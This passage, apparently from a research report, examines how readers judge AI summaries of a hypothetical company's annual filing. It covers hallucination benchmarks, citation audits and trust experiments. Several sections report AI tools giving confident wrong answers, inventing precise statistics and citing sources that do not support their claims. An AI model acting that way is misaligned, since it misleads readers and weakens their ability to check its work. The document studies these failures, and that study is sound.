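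Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy and a main score of 46, while Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest main score, 54. Artificial Analysis reports both main scores, Fable's accuracy, and Carbon's hallucination rate. The other figures in the table are approximations derived from the definitions.

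| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Share right among right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 11% | 93% |

Fable could answer more of the questions, but a much larger share of the answers it gave were wrong. The last column is the most useful for a reader with an answer in front of them.

Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Since it was not among the top three on the main score, it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. A model can get a low rate with very little knowledge, since one that declined every question would have a rate of zero. On the first version, a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%.

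Models have improved much on this test. The best main score in the original paper was 4.8, and GPT-6 Astra later reached 44 on the first version of the test. Some of the improvement comes from better knowledge, which raises the score even if a model is just as likely to guess as before. Artificial Analysis attributed most of GPT-5.5's 14-point gain over GPT-5.4 to knowledge.

AA-Omniscience tests recall, which is a different skill from working with a document, so its rates can't be applied to summaries. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 answered 57% of the recall questions correctly but passed only 36% of the tasks based on a document. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 31% on recall and 62% on documents.

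### The confidence readers infer

A model with well-calibrated internal probabilities may still not convey them to its reader. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) measured this gap. Participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared those estimates with the model's internal confidence and with whether the answer was correct.

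People who read the explanations that models normally write overestimated how often the answers were right. They were also worse than the models' own probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

The researchers then had the models reword their explanations to express more or less certainty, depending on the models' internal confidence. People's estimates came closer to the model's confidence, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong. This suggests that some useful information inside the model is lost in ordinary prose. The models were older ones, up to GPT-4o, and the questions were multiple-choice or short-answer, so the gap may be larger or smaller for a current model's summary of a 10-K.

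In the Harrow summary, "revenue grew 7.8%" and "leverage is comfortably within the covenant" sound equally certain, although the second claim depends on more choices. A reader has no reason to think the claims differ in certainty unless the model's wording shows it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies publish guidelines for how their models should behave, and both sets call for honest expressions of uncertainty. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks a confident right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It says the model should express uncertainty when this would or should affect what the user does, and should take more care over this when the stakes are high.

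Kalai and colleagues describe OpenAI's ranking as vague because it doesn't assign values to the outcomes. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, declining to answer could be worth 0.1 or 0.9 without changing the order. At 0.1, the model should answer whenever it is more than 10% sure, and at 0.9, only when it is more than 90% sure. An investor deciding on a loan to Harrow would want a threshold close to 90%, while someone looking for ideas might prefer 10%.

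Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the model should be calibrated. It should acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. Deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy also count as a failure of honesty, so a model that hedged every sentence about Harrow would fall short of this standard too.

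Test results are better evidence of how the models behave than these documents, which describe what the companies want. For example, GPT-5.5's record on AA-Omniscience is hard to reconcile with a ranking that treats a confident wrong answer as the worst outcome.

### Why confidence does not cover the assumptions

Suppose the model gives 99% confidence to "revenue grew 7.8%". That may be reasonable, because Harrow's total revenue did grow 7.8%. But the 99% applies only to whether the statement is right under the definition the model used, and the reader may have wanted a different one.

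If a total revenue figure has a 99% chance of being correct, and there is a 60% chance that the reader wants total revenue rather than tool sales, the chance that the figure answers their question is 0.99 × 0.6, or about 59%. To give a useful overall confidence, the model would need to estimate both the chance that the figure is correct and the chance that it is the one the reader wants. A request to rate a statement normally prompts the model to consider only whether the statement is correct.

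Calibration tests can't reveal a mismatch between the model's definition and the reader's unless the person marking the answers uses the reader's definition. A model could therefore have an expected calibration error of zero across hundreds of summaries that all use definitions their readers didn't intend. The tests also miss omissions, because the model can't attach a percentage to a statement it never wrote, such as one about the leasing customer.

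Asking about the assumption directly is more useful, for example, "How sure are you that Harrow's lenders allow restructuring costs to be added back to EBITDA?" If the loan agreement is not in the uploaded file, the model has no basis for a confident answer, and a reply of 95% would be a reason to trust its other percentages less.

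## What citations prove and what incomplete citations leave unchecked

A citation gives the reader a place to look, which a confidence percentage does not. If the Harrow summary puts "p. 88" after its net income figure, the reader can open page 88 and compare the two. The citation establishes that there is a passage to check, but not that the passage supports the statement or that the model relied on it when it wrote.

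Developers can guarantee that a cited passage exists. Anthropic, for example, offers a feature that ties each citation to exact characters in the source document, as Onweller, Lumer and colleagues note in *Cited but Not Verified* (2026). A model that writes its own page numbers, however, may cite the wrong page or one that doesn't exist. In both cases, somebody still has to read the passage to check that it supports the claim.

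### Recall and precision on the Harrow summary

Researchers usually score citations by citation recall, the share of statements that their citations fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. According to *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026), Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang introduced both measures in a 2023 study of AI search engines, which found that the cited sources often did not support the systems' claims.

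Suppose 12 of the 20 Harrow statements carry citations, 15 citations in all, and the reader checks every one.

| | Statements | Citations | Citations that support the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations fully support the statement | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| Citation does not support the statement | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| No citation | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 15 | 12 |

Precision = 12 ÷ 15 = 80%

Recall = 9 ÷ 20 = 45%

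A supplier could truthfully advertise the 80% precision, even though 11 of the 20 statements lack adequate support. Most of the gap between precision and recall comes from the eight statements with no citation, which precision doesn't count. A summary with one correctly cited statement and nineteen uncited ones would have 100% precision and 5% recall.

All eight uncited statements may be correct, so recall of 45% doesn't mean that 55% of the statements are wrong. But the reader can't confirm those eight by following citations. Even a fully supported statement can mislead, as "revenue grew 7.8%" does.

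Published audits adapt these definitions. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, first exclude sentences that don't need a citation. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, report "citation accuracy", their name for precision, and "citation thoroughness", the share of all possible correct citations that an answer includes. If Harrow's net income appears in three places in the filing, a statement with one correct citation scores one third for thoroughness. A low thoroughness score therefore matters little to a reader who needs only one good passage.

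### How citations fail

A reader can spot some failures from the summary alone and others only by opening the source, but one kind stays hidden even then.

| Failure | Can the reader see it in the summary? |
|---|---|
| No citation | Yes |
| Citation to a whole document | Yes |
| Real passage that does not support the statement | No, only by reading the passage |
| Secondary source in place of the filing | Yes, if the tool displays the source's name |
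| Source that the tool attached after writing the answer | No, and reading the source doesn't reveal it either |
| Calculated figure with cited inputs but no formula | The missing formula, yes; a wrong choice of input, no |

It can even be unclear whether a citation is missing. A single citation at the end of a paragraph may cover only the last sentence or all of them. The software that Onweller and colleagues use to score citations counts it as covering every uncited sentence before it in the passage, and many readers probably assume the same. If Harrow's paragraph on debt ends with a citation for the $600m of net debt, the claim that "leverage is comfortably within the covenant" may look cited too.

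Suppose a model puts "Harrow 10-K" after each of twenty statements. If the filing supports all twenty, citation precision and recall are both 100%, but a reader who wants to check a statement still has to search 200 pages. High scores are much less useful when the citations don't point to a page or passage.

A citation to a real but inadequate passage is harder to catch because the passage is usually on the right subject. The covenant statement might cite the page that contains the cap of 3.75 times EBITDA. A reader who opens that page will find the covenant and the number, and may stop there, but the cap alone can't support the word "comfortably". Hirsch and colleagues found a worse problem when they inspected one research tool's reports by hand. The reports repeatedly gave precise, invented statistics and cited sources that did not contain them.

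Tools with web access may cite a news story or an investor site for a figure that came from the filing. The tool's statement can match the story exactly and pass any test of precision. But the journalist may have rounded the figure, chosen the adjusted version or made a mistake, and Harrow's executives certified the 10-K, not the story. Similarly, Hirsch and colleagues found that one system's final reports sometimes cited working notes from another of its components instead of the source documents.

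Some tools write the answer first and look for sources afterwards. Comparing such a source with the statement is still useful, because a page can support a statement even if the tool found it later. But the reader can't tell from the citation where the statement came from. A search for pages that resemble an answer also tends to find pages that agree with it, so it is unlikely to turn up a conflicting passage, such as the loan agreement's definition of EBITDA.

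A calculated figure can be wrong for the reader's purpose even when every citation is correct. Suppose the summary gives leverage as 3.2 times EBITDA and cites one page for the $600m of debt and another for the $186m of EBITDA. A reader who checks both pages will find those numbers but won't learn that the lenders use an EBITDA of $166m.

### Audits of search and research tools

Most recent audits cover tools that search the web and write a cited report, a harder task than summarising one filing. Onweller and colleagues at the accounting and consulting firm PwC tested 14 models on research questions. They checked whether each citation's link opened, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The table shows six of the eleven commercial models.

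| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A hurried reader will notice whether a link works and whether the page is about the right company. Both were nearly always fine here, but the factual claims failed about half the time for several models. The last column may be somewhat too harsh, because an AI judge checked the claims and failed any it was unsure about. The companies have since released newer models, though Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both did worse than their predecessors in the table.

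When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on a model's searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported their facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores for links and topics stayed above 92%. The exact figures deserve little weight, because GPT-5.4's support rate barely changed between 50 and 100 calls, then more than halved between 100 and 150. But the rate fell for both models, which is a reason not to take a long list of sources as a sign of careful work.

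Other audits give OpenAI's research tool similar scores. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues ran 303 questions through nine public systems and put GPT-5's deep research mode at 79% for citation accuracy in August 2025. *ReportBench* (2025) found that 79% of the tool's cited statements matched their source. A test cited in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) gave it 78%, against 94% for Claude with search. The audits disagree about Google's Gemini research tool, which got 73% in *ReportBench* and 50% in the results table of Narayanan Venkit and colleagues.

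A tool's mode matters as much as its brand. GPT-5's ordinary web search scored 31% in the same table, less than half of what its research mode scored. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also counted sources that a tool lists but never cites. You.com's research mode listed an average of 57 sources per answer and left two-thirds of them uncited. The uncited sources make an answer look better documented without supporting any particular statement.

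All of these figures are closer to precision than to recall. Hirsch and colleagues measured recall for three open-source research systems on 20 questions and traced each failure to its cause. Some sentences were hallucinations, meaning here that the part of the system that wrote them had no support for them in its input. In the other failures, supporting material existed but the citation was missing or incomplete. The last column of the table is a rough calculation from their published figures.

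| System | Citation recall | Share of failures that were hallucinations | Implied share of sentences with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q (Nvidia) | 58.7% | 31% | 13% |
| MS-Agent (ModelScope) | 28.5% | 11% | 8% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 95% | 88% |

MS-Agent had half the recall of AI-Q but probably fewer invented statements. Its citations were bad, but much of what it wrote was faithful to what it had read. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, mostly made things up. Poor citations can therefore mean either sloppy referencing or fabrication, and the reader can't tell which without looking for the evidence elsewhere.

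In the same study, the components that worked on one document at a time made the fewest mistakes, with error rates from 0.9% to 14.9%, while an AI-Q component that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62% of its sentences. The single-document result is encouraging for someone who uploads one 10-K, although a web page is usually far shorter than a filing. Hirsch and colleagues also excluded figures in tables, which are often what a reader of a 10-K most wants to check.

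They also told AI-Q not to use information without a citation. On 50 questions, precision rose from 88% to 91% and recall from 65% to 70%. Each figure has a standard error of two to four points, so the gains are uncertain, but the instruction is only one sentence long and did not reduce the quality of the reports.

### References in nine chatbots

The audits measure citations but don't show what readers do with them. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, April 2026) examined both the references and a small group of users. In July 2025, the researchers put 30 questions on sports, politics, geography, science and literature to nine systems and collected 1,517 references from the 270 answers. The systems included ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Perplexity, most now well out of date.

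One researcher rated every reference from 1 to 4 on five qualities, including accuracy, then settled the ratings with the other researcher. References that didn't exist or wouldn't open got the lowest mark for accuracy and relevance. ChatGPT's references averaged 3.25 for accuracy, Claude's 3.23 and Gemini's 3.19. Qwen had the lowest average, 2.27, and the other five systems fell between Gemini and Qwen. These ratings apply to the sources themselves, so a reference could get a 4 for accuracy and still not support the sentence that cited it. The scores are therefore not comparable with citation precision.

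The number of references also varied, from 2.1 per answer for DeepSeek to 10 for Claude. Claude gave exactly 10 in every answer, which Ouyang and Narechania attribute to a limit built into the product. Ten references may therefore reflect that limit rather than the amount of evidence.

In the second part, 12 undergraduates used all nine systems. The researchers showed them questions and answers and asked them to judge the answers' accuracy. The researchers didn't mention references, so that any checking would be the students' own idea, and recorded when the students hovered over or clicked a reference.

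Hover and click rates were highest for ChatGPT, at only about 22% and 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even with systems whose references had scored poorly. The students often agreed with an answer without looking at any source, although judging accuracy was their whole task.

Twelve students at one university are too few for precise rates, and none of them had money at stake. The rates are also hard to interpret because the researchers don't state in the main text what each rate is a share of. ChatGPT gave 9.5 references per answer on average. If the 12% is a share of references, students opened about one source per answer, which is reasonable. If it is a share of answers, they opened no sources for nearly nine in ten answers. The researchers also didn't report how often the students' judgements were right, so the study can't show how much harm the lack of checking did.

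### Whether irrelevant citations raise trust

If readers seldom open sources, a citation may affect them by its presence alone. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides the strongest evidence for this, from a randomised experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Participants read real answers from Google's AI search on nine subjects, such as gun control and inflation, and rated how much they trusted them. Reference links raised both trust and willingness to share the answer. The increase was the same even when the links were invalid, for example because they were broken or invented. The increase was larger among people with less education.

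Participants did not choose these questions or have to act on the answers. An analyst with a loan to approve might check the sources more carefully. Still, Li and Aral registered their plan in advance and used a large sample, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask their own questions on a website in March 2024. Each participant saw short ChatGPT answers with zero, one or five citations, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The site generated each answer first, then searched Google for sources. For some participants, it replaced the sources with random links from other people's questions.

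Average trust on a ten-point scale was 7.73 with no citation, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so most of the increase came from the first citation. When the citations were random, the gain fell from about 0.39 points to 0.13. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but a gain of 0.13 may be due to chance.

The penalty for random links is hard to explain. The site displayed citations as bare numerals and showed the address only when someone moved the mouse over one, which participants did for 9.8% of the answers that had citations. Otherwise, a random link looked exactly like a relevant one, so it shouldn't have affected trust. Part of the penalty probably reflects differences between the people in each group. The analysis also treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave around ten, which makes the results look more certain than they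 are.

In *Search Arena* (2025), where people compare answers from AI search tools, answers with more citations tended to win, and irrelevant citations helped almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). People who compare answers about scientific literature seem to be more careful. In *SciArena* (2025), they preferred relevant and correctly placed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that they liked varied sources but fewer citations in total, and marked answers down when in-text citations did not match the reference list. None of these studies assigned citations at random, so other qualities of the answers may explain some of the preferences. But the contrast suggests that readers used to working with sources are less swayed by irrelevant citations, and professional readers of filings may belong to that group.

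Once people open a source, its content does seem to matter. Sohn, Hong and Park found in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* that participants who had opened the source accepted 58% of answers when it matched and 16% when it did not. Only six people took part, so this is weak evidence.

### Whether cited statements lend credit to uncited ones

The Harrow summary has citations on 12 of its 20 statements. A reader might trust the other 8 more because the page as a whole looks well documented, or less because their missing citations stand out. None of the experiments described here tested this. Both Ding and colleagues and Li and Aral asked people to rate whole answers, so their results can't show how a citation on one sentence affects belief in the next. A direct test would show two groups the same 20 statements, with citations on 12 for one group and on none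 for the other, and compare how much each group believed the remaining 8.

Good citations on some statements are weak evidence about the rest, because the 12 cited statements are not a random sample of the 20. A statement that repeats a number from the filing is easy to cite because one passage contains it. "Leverage is comfortably within the covenant" relies on several passages and a judgement, so it is harder to cite and more likely to be wrong. If the model cites mainly what is easy to cite, a reader who finds that nine of the 12 citations are correct learns something about how accurately it copies but little about how well it reasons.

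### What partial citations save

Partial citations are still useful because they make the cited statements much quicker to check. Suppose comparing a statement with a cited page takes two minutes and finding evidence for an uncited statement takes ten. Checking all 20 Harrow statements without citations would take 200 minutes. With the 15 citations, it would take about 134 minutes. That includes 24 minutes for the 12 cited statements, 80 for the 8 uncited ones, and another 30 because three citations turn out to be useless and the reader has to search anyway. These times are invented, but checking a citation to a precise passage will nearly always be quicker than searching 200 pages.

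In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether people check more when checking takes less effort. They had 26 creative professionals edit scripts with an AI tool that drew on 162 research documents. In both versions of the tool, numbered citations opened the source document. One version also underlined each quotation in green, yellow or red to show how well it matched the source, and took the user to the exact passage with one click.

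With the underlining, participants hovered over citations an average of 21.4 times per session, up from 3.5. This comparison favours the new design because about 95% of those hovers were on the coloured underlines, which the other version didn't have. Hovers on the numbered citations fell to about 1.2. The number of times people opened a source rose from 1.8 to 2.6, which could be due to chance, although looks of under 30 seconds became more common. Participants did not find verification easier, and the study didn't measure time saved.

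More usefully, Xu and colleagues found that simple text matching could catch bad quotations. It flagged 84 of the 1,340 quotations as doubtful, and when they read those 84, 79 were wrong, mostly because the model had invented the words or credited them to the wrong document. A reader can do much the same by asking the model to quote the filing word for word and searching the filing for each quotation, though a match shows only that the words are there.

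But the 8 uncited statements in the example above take 80 of the 134 minutes to check, so if a reader starts with the quick checks and runs out of time, most of the statements they skip will be uncited. On a page like Harrow's, the skipped statements are likely to include the judgement about leverage.

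## How polished presentation changes what readers accept

A reader who runs out of time to check a statement such as "leverage is comfortably within the covenant" has to accept or reject it largely on how it reads. In experiments, people in this position accept many wrong AI answers, and some features of presentation make them accept more. But a reader who simply becomes more suspicious will also reject correct statements, which make up most of a good summary.

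### When suspicion makes a reader less accurate

Suppose an AI tool is right 90% of the time. A reader who accepts everything ends up 90% right. A sceptic keeps 85% of the right answers and corrects half of the wrong ones, which gives

0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.765 + 0.05 = 81.5%

The sceptic avoids half the errors that come from over-reliance, but adds a larger number through under-reliance, rejecting 13.5 right answers in every hundred. The table also includes a selective reader, who corrects as many errors as the sceptic but rejects far fewer right answers.

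| Reader | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Sceptic | 85% | 50% | 81.5% |
| Selective reader | 98% | 50% | 93.2% |

Doubting a tool's answers raises accuracy only if it removes more errors than it creates. If the tool is 90% right, a reader who corrects half of its errors breaks even by wrongly rejecting one in 18 of its right answers. If the tool is 98% right, the same reader breaks even at one in 98. Readers therefore need to be more selective about which answers they reject when the tool is more accurate.

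These percentages give both mistakes equal weight, but a lender wouldn't. If accepting a wrong statement does more than 2.7 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the sceptic does better than the reader who accepts everything, despite being less accurate. Accepting a wrong statement about Harrow's covenant could easily do that much more harm than wasting an hour doubting a correct one, though a mistake about which tools Harrow sells probably wouldn't.

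### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Chatbots rarely answer without adding supporting details. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) calls these details an explanation, whether or not they describe how the model reached its answer. The researchers think models add them by default because people prefer longer responses and developers train models on those preferences.

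The researchers first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions while thinking aloud. The participants treated contradictions in an explanation as a sign of unreliability and looked for sources to verify the details. The researchers then tested these features in an experiment with 308 people, who answered difficult questions with the help of a fictional model called Theta. They had prepared Theta's responses in advance using ChatGPT and Perplexity. Each participant saw right and wrong answers, with and without an explanation, and with and without clickable sources.

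| Feature of the response | Reliance on right answers | Reliance on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Higher | Higher |
| Sources | Higher, but by less than with an explanation | Lower |

An explanation therefore made people more willing to accept an answer whether or not it was right. That can still raise their accuracy if the tool is nearly always right, as the calculation above shows, but it does harm if the tool is often wrong. Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, which is more encouraging than Li and Aral's finding that even invalid links raise trust. One likely reason for the difference is that Kim and colleagues asked people to answer a question correctly, which gave them more reason to use the sources than people who were only rating their trust.

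Explanations and sources also made participants more confident in their own answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. This could matter for a summary of a filing. If the Harrow summary says that leverage is comfortable "because net debt is 3.2 times adjusted EBITDA, against a cap of 3.75", the detail makes the sentence more convincing, and a satisfied reader won't ask which EBITDA the lenders use.

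People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when they saw no explanation. The evidence for this result is weaker than for the others because the contradictions arose naturally and were not randomly assigned. The chatbot may have contradicted itself on questions where people would have doubted its answer anyway.

Still, it suggests one way polish could do harm. A rough draft of the Harrow summary might give EBITDA as $186m in one paragraph and $166m in another, and an attentive reader would question the difference. If the software then edits the draft for consistency without checking the loan agreement, it could use $186m throughout. The statement about leverage would be as misleading as before, but the reader would no longer see the discrepancy that warned of a problem.

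### How often people follow wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from giving a tool a defined task while still thinking about the result, as people do with a calculator. Their preprint reports three experiments at the Wharton School, with a total of 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials.

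The participants solved seven short puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with AI access could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer at random about half the time and the obvious wrong one otherwise, always with a short, confident rationale.

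In the first experiment, 121 people worked without AI and 238 had access to it. Those with access opened the chat on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the AI's correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The table gives these rates for all three experiments.

| Experiment | Right AI answers followed | Wrong AI answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (359 people in a laboratory) | 92.7% | 79.8% |
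| 2 (485 people), no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| 3 (450 people), no bonus or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| 3, bonus and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

The 79.8% overstates the AI's influence because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of by themselves, so many participants who followed it would have made the same mistake alone. People without AI got only 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access got 71.0% right when the AI was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Since Shaw and Nave assigned both access and the AI's accuracy at random, the drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. If the AI affected only the puzzles on which people opened the chat, it lowered their accuracy on those by about 27 percentage points, which is a large effect but much smaller than four out of five.

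AI access also raised people's confidence in their answers, from 65.3% to 77.0%, even though about half of the AI's answers were wrong. Participants who happened to get more of these wrong answers were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, which recorded confidence for each puzzle, people were about equally confident whether the AI was right or wrong. A reader's confidence after consulting an AI is therefore weak evidence that the answer is good.

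In the first experiment, people who said they trusted AI more followed more wrong answers, while those who did better on a short reasoning test followed fewer.

The puzzles are very different from a 10-K. Each took about a minute, and participants had all the information they needed to find the right answer. A reader of the Harrow summary can't work out the lenders' definition of EBITDA by thinking harder. All of the AI's answers were confident, so the experiments show how people respond to confident prose but not how much of that response is due to the style.

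### Time pressure, money and feedback

The second experiment gave about half of the participants 30 seconds per puzzle. On a puzzle that everyone attempted without AI, accuracy was 32.6% with the time limit and 46.9% without it. Under time pressure, people who opened the chat at least twice got 71.3% of the puzzles right when the AI was right, but 12.1% when it was wrong. Similarly, a good summary helps an analyst most when a deadline is an hour away, which is also when they are least able to recover from a bad one.

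In the third experiment, some participants could earn 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among participants without bonuses or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they were not simply more suspicious of it. They still followed more than half of the wrong answers.

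Overrides like these would not necessarily improve on accepting every answer. Participants in the first experiment rejected 7.3% of right answers and 20.2% of wrong ones. Even if they had replaced every wrong answer they rejected with the right one, overriding at these rates would be better than accepting everything only if the AI was right less than about 73% of the time. For the group with bonuses and feedback, the limit is about 84%. These limits are only illustrative, since people would presumably behave differently with a more accurate AI. But they suggest that with a tool that is 98% right, acting on a general sense that something is off would do more harm than good unless readers used it only as a reason to look the statement up.

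Shaw and Nave combined money with feedback, so their experiment can't show which one helped. This matters because investors have plenty of money at stake but get little feedback. Someone who lends to Harrow because its leverage is "comfortable" may learn a year later that it wasn't, or may never learn if profits recover.

### Interactive tools and investors' view of their own ability

Presentation can also change how readers judge their own ability. In *Interactivity and Illusions of Ability*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Washington, Croom (2025) tested whether people who use an interactive AI tool come to think they themselves are better at analysing companies.

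In the first of three experiments, 264 accounting students read earnings releases from two invented sportswear companies and answered five questions about each. One group typed their questions to "FinGPT", a chatbot that replied word by word. Another group saw the same questions and essentially the same answers on a static page. The rest had no AI. Afterwards, all the students rated, on a scale from 1 to 11, how well they could answer questions about another company's 10-K without help. They also took a ten-question quiz on what they had read.

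| | Rating of own ability (1 to 11) | Quiz score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive chatbot | 6.69 | 6.05 |
| Fixed page of AI answers | 6.22 | 6.65 |
| No AI | 6.11 | 4.62 |

Both forms of AI help raised quiz scores well above those of students who worked alone. But the students who used the chatbot rated themselves highest and learned less than those who read the fixed page. Croom attributes the ratings to the sense of control that the back-and-forth gives users, which makes it harder to tell their own contribution from the tool's. He suggests that the chatbot users scored lower than the page readers because people who can easily ask again remember how they got the information better than the information itself.

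The quiz result is firmer than the self-rating result. Croom tested the gap in self-ratings between the chatbot and the fixed page with a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. The gap would narrowly miss the conventional threshold for significance on the more usual two-tailed test.

A second experiment, with 120 students, let everyone ask questions but gave one group a clumsier chatbot that took 30 seconds to reply, showed one response at a time and mixed in material the user hadn't asked for. Users of the smoother version again rated themselves higher, 6.66 against 6.13, though the evidence was again borderline. Of Croom's experiments, this one comes closest to testing polish, because both groups could get the same information and the smoother tool delivered it better.

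The third experiment recruited 389 people with experience of investing in shares. Users of the interactive tool felt more able to evaluate the company as an investment than users of the fixed page (8.48 against 7.89) when the questions required comparison and interpretation, but not when they only asked for a figure. People seem to take more credit for the tool's work when they could not easily have done it themselves.

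The evidence that this affects investment decisions is weaker. Croom did not find the pattern he had predicted in how interactivity affected willingness to invest. He found only an indirect link, in which interactivity on complex tasks made people feel more able, and people who felt more able were more willing to invest. Because he did not randomly assign how able people felt, something else may explain why those who felt more able were more willing to invest.

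FinGPT's answers were accurate by design, and Croom told participants to rely on them, so the experiments don't measure how often people accept errors. They are still relevant to the common advice to question a chatbot about its summary. A reader who asks it about Harrow's revenue, debt and covenant may come away feeling that they have analysed the company, when they have mostly read the model's analysis piece by piece. The questions can still be worthwhile if they bring out a definition that the summary left unstated, but the students had no need to look for one.

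### AI summaries above news articles

A summary can also change how people read the original. Tony Cho, Allen Huang, Joseph Pacelli and Kristina Rennekamp studied the AI summaries that *The Wall Street Journal* places on some of its articles. According to LeCompte's *Effects of AI-generated Financial News Summaries*, they used 1,734 articles about 158 companies, published between July 2024 and June 2025. About a third of the articles had a summary. They also ran an experiment in which graduate business students read randomly assigned articles with or without a summary.

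Ethier (2026) reports in *New Harvard Business School Research Takes Aim At Some Of AI’s Biggest* that articles with summaries led to more trading and stronger market reactions. In the experiment, summaries seemed to improve comprehension and recall of the full article, which counts against the common fear that summaries encourage skimming. They also drew readers' attention to the points they highlighted.

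The experiment gives better evidence of the effects of summaries than the market data does. If the newspaper was more likely to summarise important stories, those articles would have moved prices even without summaries. Heavier trading also does not show that investors understood the news better, since a summary with a misleading emphasis may lead them to trade more.

The effect on attention helps when a summary highlights the right points. A Harrow shareholder who first reads "total revenue grew 7.8%" may remember the growth better after reading the whole filing. But they may pay less attention to the note about the leasing customer, because nothing in the summary marked it as important. Unlike the students, who had the complete article, someone who reads only the summary gets its emphasis without the rest of the text to balance it.

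### Documents that look finished

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) looks at how people behave when an AI produces a finished piece of work. The company analysed 9,830 conversations with its Claude models from one week in January 2026 and recorded whether users took steps such as clarifying their goal or checking a fact. In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, code or an interactive tool.

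| User behaviour | Difference in conversations with artifacts (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Questioned the model's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Identified missing context | −5.2 |

Users put more effort into instructing Claude when it was making a document or tool, but less into examining the result. One of Anthropic's suggested explanations is that polished output looks finished, so users see no need to question it.

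The 3.7-point difference in fact-checking is consistent with an effect of polish, but the data are observational and can't show that polish caused it. Anthropic compared conversations with and without artifacts, not polished documents with rough ones. It also raises two other possible explanations. Facts matter less in the design of a web page than in a legal analysis, and people who ask for code often test it by running it outside the conversation.

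The company also found that users who built on earlier replies were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who did not, and it advises people to stay in the conversation. That comparison has a similar weakness, because a longer conversation gives the user more chances to question something. Croom's results are another reason to be cautious about the advice, since his students learned less from a conversation than from a page of text. The reader's choice of questions probably matters more than the length of the conversation.

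### When summaries leave readers better off

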